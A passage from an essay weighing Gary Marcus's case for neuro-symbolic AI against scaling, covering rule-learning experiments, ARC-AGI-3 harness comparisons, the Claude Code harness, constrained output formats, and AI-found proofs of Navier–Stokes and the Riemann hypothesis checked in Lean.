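|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

Varied data mattered more than the design of the network. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or more. A plain network with no attention reached 100%. It was much larger than the networks Marcus tested in the 1990s, but similar in kind.

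This helps explain Marcus's experiment with even numbers, where the last digit of every training example was 0. Li and Webb's networks also took shortcuts when the data allowed it. In one test with 100 words, each word appeared in training in only one role, either A or B. The networks did almost perfectly on new examples that kept those roles, but failed when the words swapped roles.

The experiment reproduced only part of Yang and colleagues' findings, because the small networks applied the rule by a different method. They also needed far more examples than the infants. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the flip rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and reached 100% only after training on 100,000.

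### Astra's notes

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that a language model can also invent symbols for a new situation. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that Astra had written logical rules describing how each game worked, and had developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note that began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". This recorded the level and the direction that part of a mechanism was pointing.

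Kambhampati's experiment showed that written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. Astra's notes are better evidence because Astra needed them later in the game, since the standard harness carried them forward but did not preserve the model's earlier reasoning. The notes show that Astra can describe a game in symbols, but they evidently left out much of what it used to play well. When a different harness also preserved the hidden reasoning and summarised long sessions, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

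Marcus found the result "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works. He deserves some credit for insisting that such models would be useful. But if Astra learned to build them in training, Sutton would have predicted them too, since he wants agents that can make discoveries themselves rather than agents with our discoveries built in.

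### The Mathematical Olympiad without Lean

Google DeepMind tried both approaches in the same competition. In 2024, AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean after people had translated the problems. In 2025, the company entered a version of Gemini that worked "end-to-end in natural language", as its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put it in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*. The model explored several solutions at once and finished within the contestants' time limit. It won gold with 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model got the same score and, as Willison noted, solved the same five of the six problems.

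By July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned perfect scores, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same.

These results show that a system can reason at this level without a proof checker, which many people would have doubted in 2024, but they don't show that the checker was holding AlphaProof back. The 2025 models had an extra year of progress, and that summer the start-up Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. The Gemini model also had a different kind of human help. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave it a selection of good solutions to other problems and general advice on tackling Olympiad questions.

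### Symbols in the training data

Marcus can reply that general learning gets much of its symbolic ability from work people did with symbols, since language models train on programs, proofs and worked algebra. In an extreme case from 2024, a Google DeepMind team trained a transformer to play chess at grandmaster level without searching. But its training data contained some 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess program that does search, so the network learned to approximate the results of Stockfish's searches.

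Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, accept that networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced. They conclude that logic and grammar describe the problems a mind has to solve, but that people's ability to combine ideas no longer shows that the mind manipulates symbols. For building AGI, the origin of the data matters less than what the network can do after training, just as we credit people with understanding algebra even though they learned it from textbooks.

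### Rules without a guarantee

A network that has learned a rule may still break it. Llama3-70B failed 5% of the ABA and ABB problems, which a few lines of ordinary code could solve every time. Such failures are a good reason to check a network's answers independently when mistakes would be serious, but they are not a strong objection to AGI in the sense of human-level ability, because human reasoning isn't guaranteed to be correct either.

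AI companies now provide such checks for some of their most important results. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof in Lean. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's guarantee covers only the formal proof, so readers still have to check the paper's argument.

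### What infants start with

Marcus also argues that human minds don't begin as blank general learners. Babies seem to be born ready to track objects and look for causes. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that children learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions and are much less impressive when limited to as many words as a child gets. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that many critics of scaling are convinced evolution gave people some basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text can't recreate.

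The genome limits how detailed this inheritance can be. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring the brain, and that animals owe much of their behaviour to these rules. Many animals can do things they have had no time to learn. A foal, for example, can stand within an hour or two of birth.

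Sutton's supporters can accept all this. Evolution found the innate structure through an enormous search, by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody wrote the result by hand. On this view, a language model's training stands in for both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair. Griffiths and colleagues add that a trained network can learn new tasks from a few examples in ways an untrained one can't, as if training had given it some innate structure.

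This answers the claim that people must supply the structure, but it doesn't reduce the data and computation that learning requires. Children inherit the results of evolution's search without having to repeat it. Designers might give a machine the same benefit by building in the right structure, though Cyc shows how hard it is to know what that structure is. The experiments with images and proteins suggest that built-in structure would help most where data are scarce, as they are for robots and for the habits of a particular workplace.

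## Whether language models with tools vindicate the hybrid view

Few people now use a language model by itself. Claude Code and similar products put a model inside a harness that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. In 2026 AI companies also used the proof checker Lean to confirm many of their mathematical results. Marcus counts these successes as victories for hybrid AI, while his critics credit the models and regard the harness and proof checker as software engineering.

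### The dispute over Claude Code

Marcus argues that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programs while telling the public that progress comes from size. In an interview quoted by Infobae, he said they do this out of pride and because a simple story attracts more money. The charge of concealment is weak, because OpenAI published an article on "harness engineering" in February 2026 and Anthropic has published several. But Infobae's columnist did not find the word "symbolic" in any of those he read.

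On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code's harness, more than 500,000 lines in all. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line section at its centre with 486 branch points, where the program can take different paths, nested up to 12 levels deep. He thought the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once, and concluded that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

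A count of branch points shows how many choices a program makes, but not what the choices are about. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, which works roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    send the conversation to the model
    if the model asks to use a tool:
        if the permissions allow it, run the tool
        add the result, or a refusal, to the conversation
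    otherwise:
        show the model's answer to the user and stop
```

Nothing in this loop is specific to programming. Claude Code's knowledge of programming is mostly in the model's weights, whereas MYCIN's rules contained what doctors knew about bacteria, and the program could not have recommended anything without them. Much the same harness can therefore serve other kinds of office work. Anthropic built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about ten days. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that most of the engineering difficulty was in safety, such as preventing the accidental deletion of files.

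Many of the harness's rules are also English sentences addressed to the model. The programmer zhanghandong, who wrote an online guide to the code, explains that Claude Code discourages needlessly complicated solutions through an instruction in its prompt, not through a program that detects them. The model has to interpret such instructions and may fail to follow them, so they are not rules in the sense that MYCIN's were.

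Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and unnecessary code whenever a new model arrives. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* describes how the team removes the whole prompt, watches where the model fails, and restores only the lines that fix those failures. For its newest models, Anthropic cut more than 80% of the prompt without lowering their scores on its programming tests. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that many of the old constraints had prevented serious mistakes, but that the models can now use their own judgement. This looks like a small example of Sutton's bitter lesson, because better models made many hand-written rules unnecessary.

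The deletions don't settle the matter, though, because they removed mainly English instructions. Cherny said that, apart from the visual interface, nearly all the remaining code handles security, permissions and automatic checks. These parts most resemble symbolic rules, and they have survived several generations of models.

The permissions in Claude Code may survive for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A shop may require a manager's key for large refunds, however clever its cashiers are. Companies would want similar limits on an AI that met every definition of AGI, so these permissions are weak evidence about whether reasoning requires symbols.

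Marcus has mixed feelings about the harness. He called its symbolic code "a mess" and told his interviewer that such additions were patches and that the field had to start again. He regards neuro-symbolic AI as only the first step towards systems with explicit knowledge and world models. Claude Code therefore supports his general prediction that companies would combine the two traditions, but it is far from the design he had in mind.

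### What a Python interpreter adds

Whether Claude Code is a hybrid depends on the definition. If any computer program can serve as the symbolic part, as Chiatti and colleagues allow, then Claude Code qualifies, and so does a chatbot with a calculator. Mättas and colleagues require symbols with a defined meaning that constrain or check what the network does. The permission rules and automatic checks probably meet that requirement, but most of the infrastructure does not. Schmid would exclude the whole product because its parts are separate modules. Marcus is right if he uses the first definition, but it is so broad that we then learn very little about how AGI will work.

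Belle and Marcus left open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic tool such as a SAT solver, but the two do different amounts of the reasoning. Suppose that a manager has to fill three shifts:

```
Ana, Ben and Carla each work a different shift
Ana cannot work mornings
Ben can work only evenings
```

A SAT solver takes conditions like these, once someone has put them into logical form, and searches for an arrangement that satisfies all of them. Here it would give Ben the evening, Ana the afternoon and Carla the morning. If no such arrangement existed, it would prove that none did. A language model that uses the solver only has to translate the problem correctly.

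With a Python interpreter, the model also has to write the procedure for finding the answer. The interpreter runs it exactly, including any mistakes. This exact execution addresses one of Marcus's oldest complaints about neural networks. But because the model worked out the procedure, success with an interpreter is weaker evidence for a separate reasoning engine.

Symbolic solvers can make discoveries too. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), the researcher Shreyas Srinivas reports that modern AI was "next to useless" in a project on algebraic laws, while conventional theorem provers excelled. He also reports that a SAT solver had settled an open problem in another project. He wrote this in January 2026, before the year's largest advances in AI mathematics, but his examples are closer to what Marcus means by symbolic reasoning than most of the code in a harness is.

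### One model in two harnesses

Marcus also claims that the symbolic parts are what make these systems better. One way to test this is to run the same model in different harnesses, as ARC Prize does with its ARC-AGI-3 games. Its standard harness carries forward only the model's notes, while its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, using the memory features that each company built for its own model.

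These results compare the same model at the same reasoning setting:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not separate the two harnesses, gives OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 a score of 100%.

 

GPT-6 Astra's run at the highest reasoning setting also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

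These effects are large, but they are not evidence for rules. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and no procedure for solving them. It gives the model back what it had already worked out. Similarly, a person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move of a game would play much better with an ordinary memory, but logic would not explain the improvement. The high score without reasoning suggests that keeping the earlier conversation accounts for much of the gain.

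If anything, the comparison is awkward for Marcus. He was delighted by the symbolic notes that Astra wrote in the standard harness, but Astra played far better when it did not have to rely on them. The hidden reasoning may also contain symbols, but if so, the model produced them.

The other test is to keep the harness the same and change the model. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. The harness was deliberately minimal throughout, so nearly all of that rise must come from the models, whether they got better at learning or had trained on similar games. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. The gap shrinks from 92 points to 55 when both models use the standard harness.

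### A format the model cannot break

An experiment that OpenAI published in August 2024 is better evidence for rules. Developers often need a model's answer in an exact format, such as a form with fixed fields, so that another program can read it. According to Infobae, OpenAI's model scored 93% on the company's test with training alone, and 100% when OpenAI added code that prevented it from departing from the format.

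Such code works by ruling out tokens. Suppose that one field of a form must contain either "true" or "false", and the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

```
          model alone    with the constraint
true         0.60               0.86
yes          0.30               0
false        0.10               0.14
```

The program removes "yes" and scales up the probabilities of the other two options so that they add up to 1. The model then picks one of the two as usual.

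The last seven percentage points matter a great deal. If a job needs 20 correctly formatted answers in a row, and each independently has a 93% chance of being formatted correctly, the job succeeds only 23% of the time. The constraint also counts as neuro-symbolic under a fairly strict definition, because formal rules restrict what the network can produce.

But the rules guarantee only the form of the answer. If the field records whether to approve a refund, the model can still approve one it should refuse. A company that never wants to refund more than $500 can put that limit in the payment program, where the model can't override it without changing the program. But nobody can write similar code to decide whether a customer's complaint is reasonable.

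### Navier–Stokes

Mathematics offers a harder test, because a proof requires new ideas as well as correct form. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a case in which it does. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out. Its speed grows without limit, although its energy stays finite.

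OpenAI gave the problem to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

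By OpenAI's account, the agents found the proof first and Lean confirmed it afterwards. AlphaProof instead searched for proofs inside Lean, which rejected every invalid step. However, OpenAI does not say whether the code the agents ran included Lean, or whether the model was trained on Lean proofs.

Marcus (2026) raised the same issue in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of other mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he asked whether the model had written each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with Lean's help. He thought the system could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. His question is fair, but outsiders can't answer it without more information from OpenAI.

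OpenAI's staff made some important decisions about managing the research. About 100 agents had unexpectedly solved a related problem, the unforced Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied the central mathematical idea.

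Other mathematicians had laid the groundwork. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used an approach devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. With help from Anthropic's models, they proved in August that the Euler equations break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models.

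### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates that count by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his description of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

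He gave one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system, using an argument that depends on repeated roots. Ordinary whole numbers have no direct equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* steps for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge said Claude made tens of such suggestions.

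The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse in a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits Alpöge's account of the early stages better than his account of the end, when Claude supplied much of the mathematics.

Lean's part in this proof is harder to separate from the discovery. Alpöge described the main ideas in ordinary mathematical language and mentioned that he and Claude had also produced a Lean version. But his attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", came to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Nobody could have checked that by hand. If Lean rejected some steps and Claude repaired them, Lean helped to complete the proof as well as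 confirm it.

The Lean version had 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A language model did most of the work of turning the proof into formal statements. In the 1980s, expert systems were held back because turning human knowledge into formal statements was slow. Zvi reports that Claude later cut the proof to 76,000 lines. A proof checker is ideal for that kind of work because it can confirm that each shorter version is still valid.

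### What Lean's approval covers

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which tests each step of a proof against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what volunteers confirmed in the day after Alpöge's announcement:

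1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result.
3. Two separate tools found that his theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several independent checkers accepted every step.

The statement needs this much attention because a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing 1 by 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but a careless translation can turn a deep problem into a trivial one. Lean can't detect that, so people have to check that the statement means what they intended. They may also have to compare the formal proof with any accompanying paper, since Anders Hansen's team found that OpenAI's two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match.

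A successful check also doesn't explain why the proof works. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Alpöge conceded that he had released his argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The lack of explanation matters a great deal to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true, but it is less relevant to whether AI systems can find proofs.

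### Where there is no theorem to check

Two days after the announcement, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Marcus pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work, which had also depended on Lean and Mathlib. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

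Marcus is right about Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. It is the best example in these results of hand-written symbolic knowledge making a difference. But he describes Lean as a "solving system", although here it mainly checked steps that Alpöge and Claude had proposed. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and control robots. Alpöge's guidance was essential, but OpenAI's agents had solved Navier–Stokes with much less guidance.

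His strongest point is that formal verification is hard to achieve outside mathematics. To use a proof checker, someone has to state the goal exactly, along with every fact the argument may rely on. This is easy to get wrong even for simple software. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

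That mistake is easy to correct, but much professional work has no complete specification. Tax software can check the arithmetic on a return and apply the right rates, but it can't prove that a trip to Lisbon was for business. A hospital's computer can reject a dose above the legal limit, but doctors may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether the diagnosis was right.

Without a checker, an AI system has no dependable way to reject its own bad ideas, and its developers have no easy, reliable source of rewards for training. This helps explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, as Marcus predicted. But it is also a problem for his preferred solution, because formal methods are hardest to apply in the subjects where language models most need help. A system with human breadth would need either good judgement that doesn't depend on a checker, or the kind of formal account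 of everyday life that Cyc's developers spent 40 years trying to write.

LeCun responded to the Riemann proof by noting that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Critics replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience, and that driverless taxis carry paying passengers. Driving gives a learner plenty of feedback, but no formal specification covers everything a careful driver should do.

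Understanding AI suggests that models might keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Programs could check parts of the plan, such as the budget and the guests' dietary needs, much as the critics in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo check travel plans. Programs couldn't determine whether the couple would enjoy the day, so the model would have to judge that itself or ask them.
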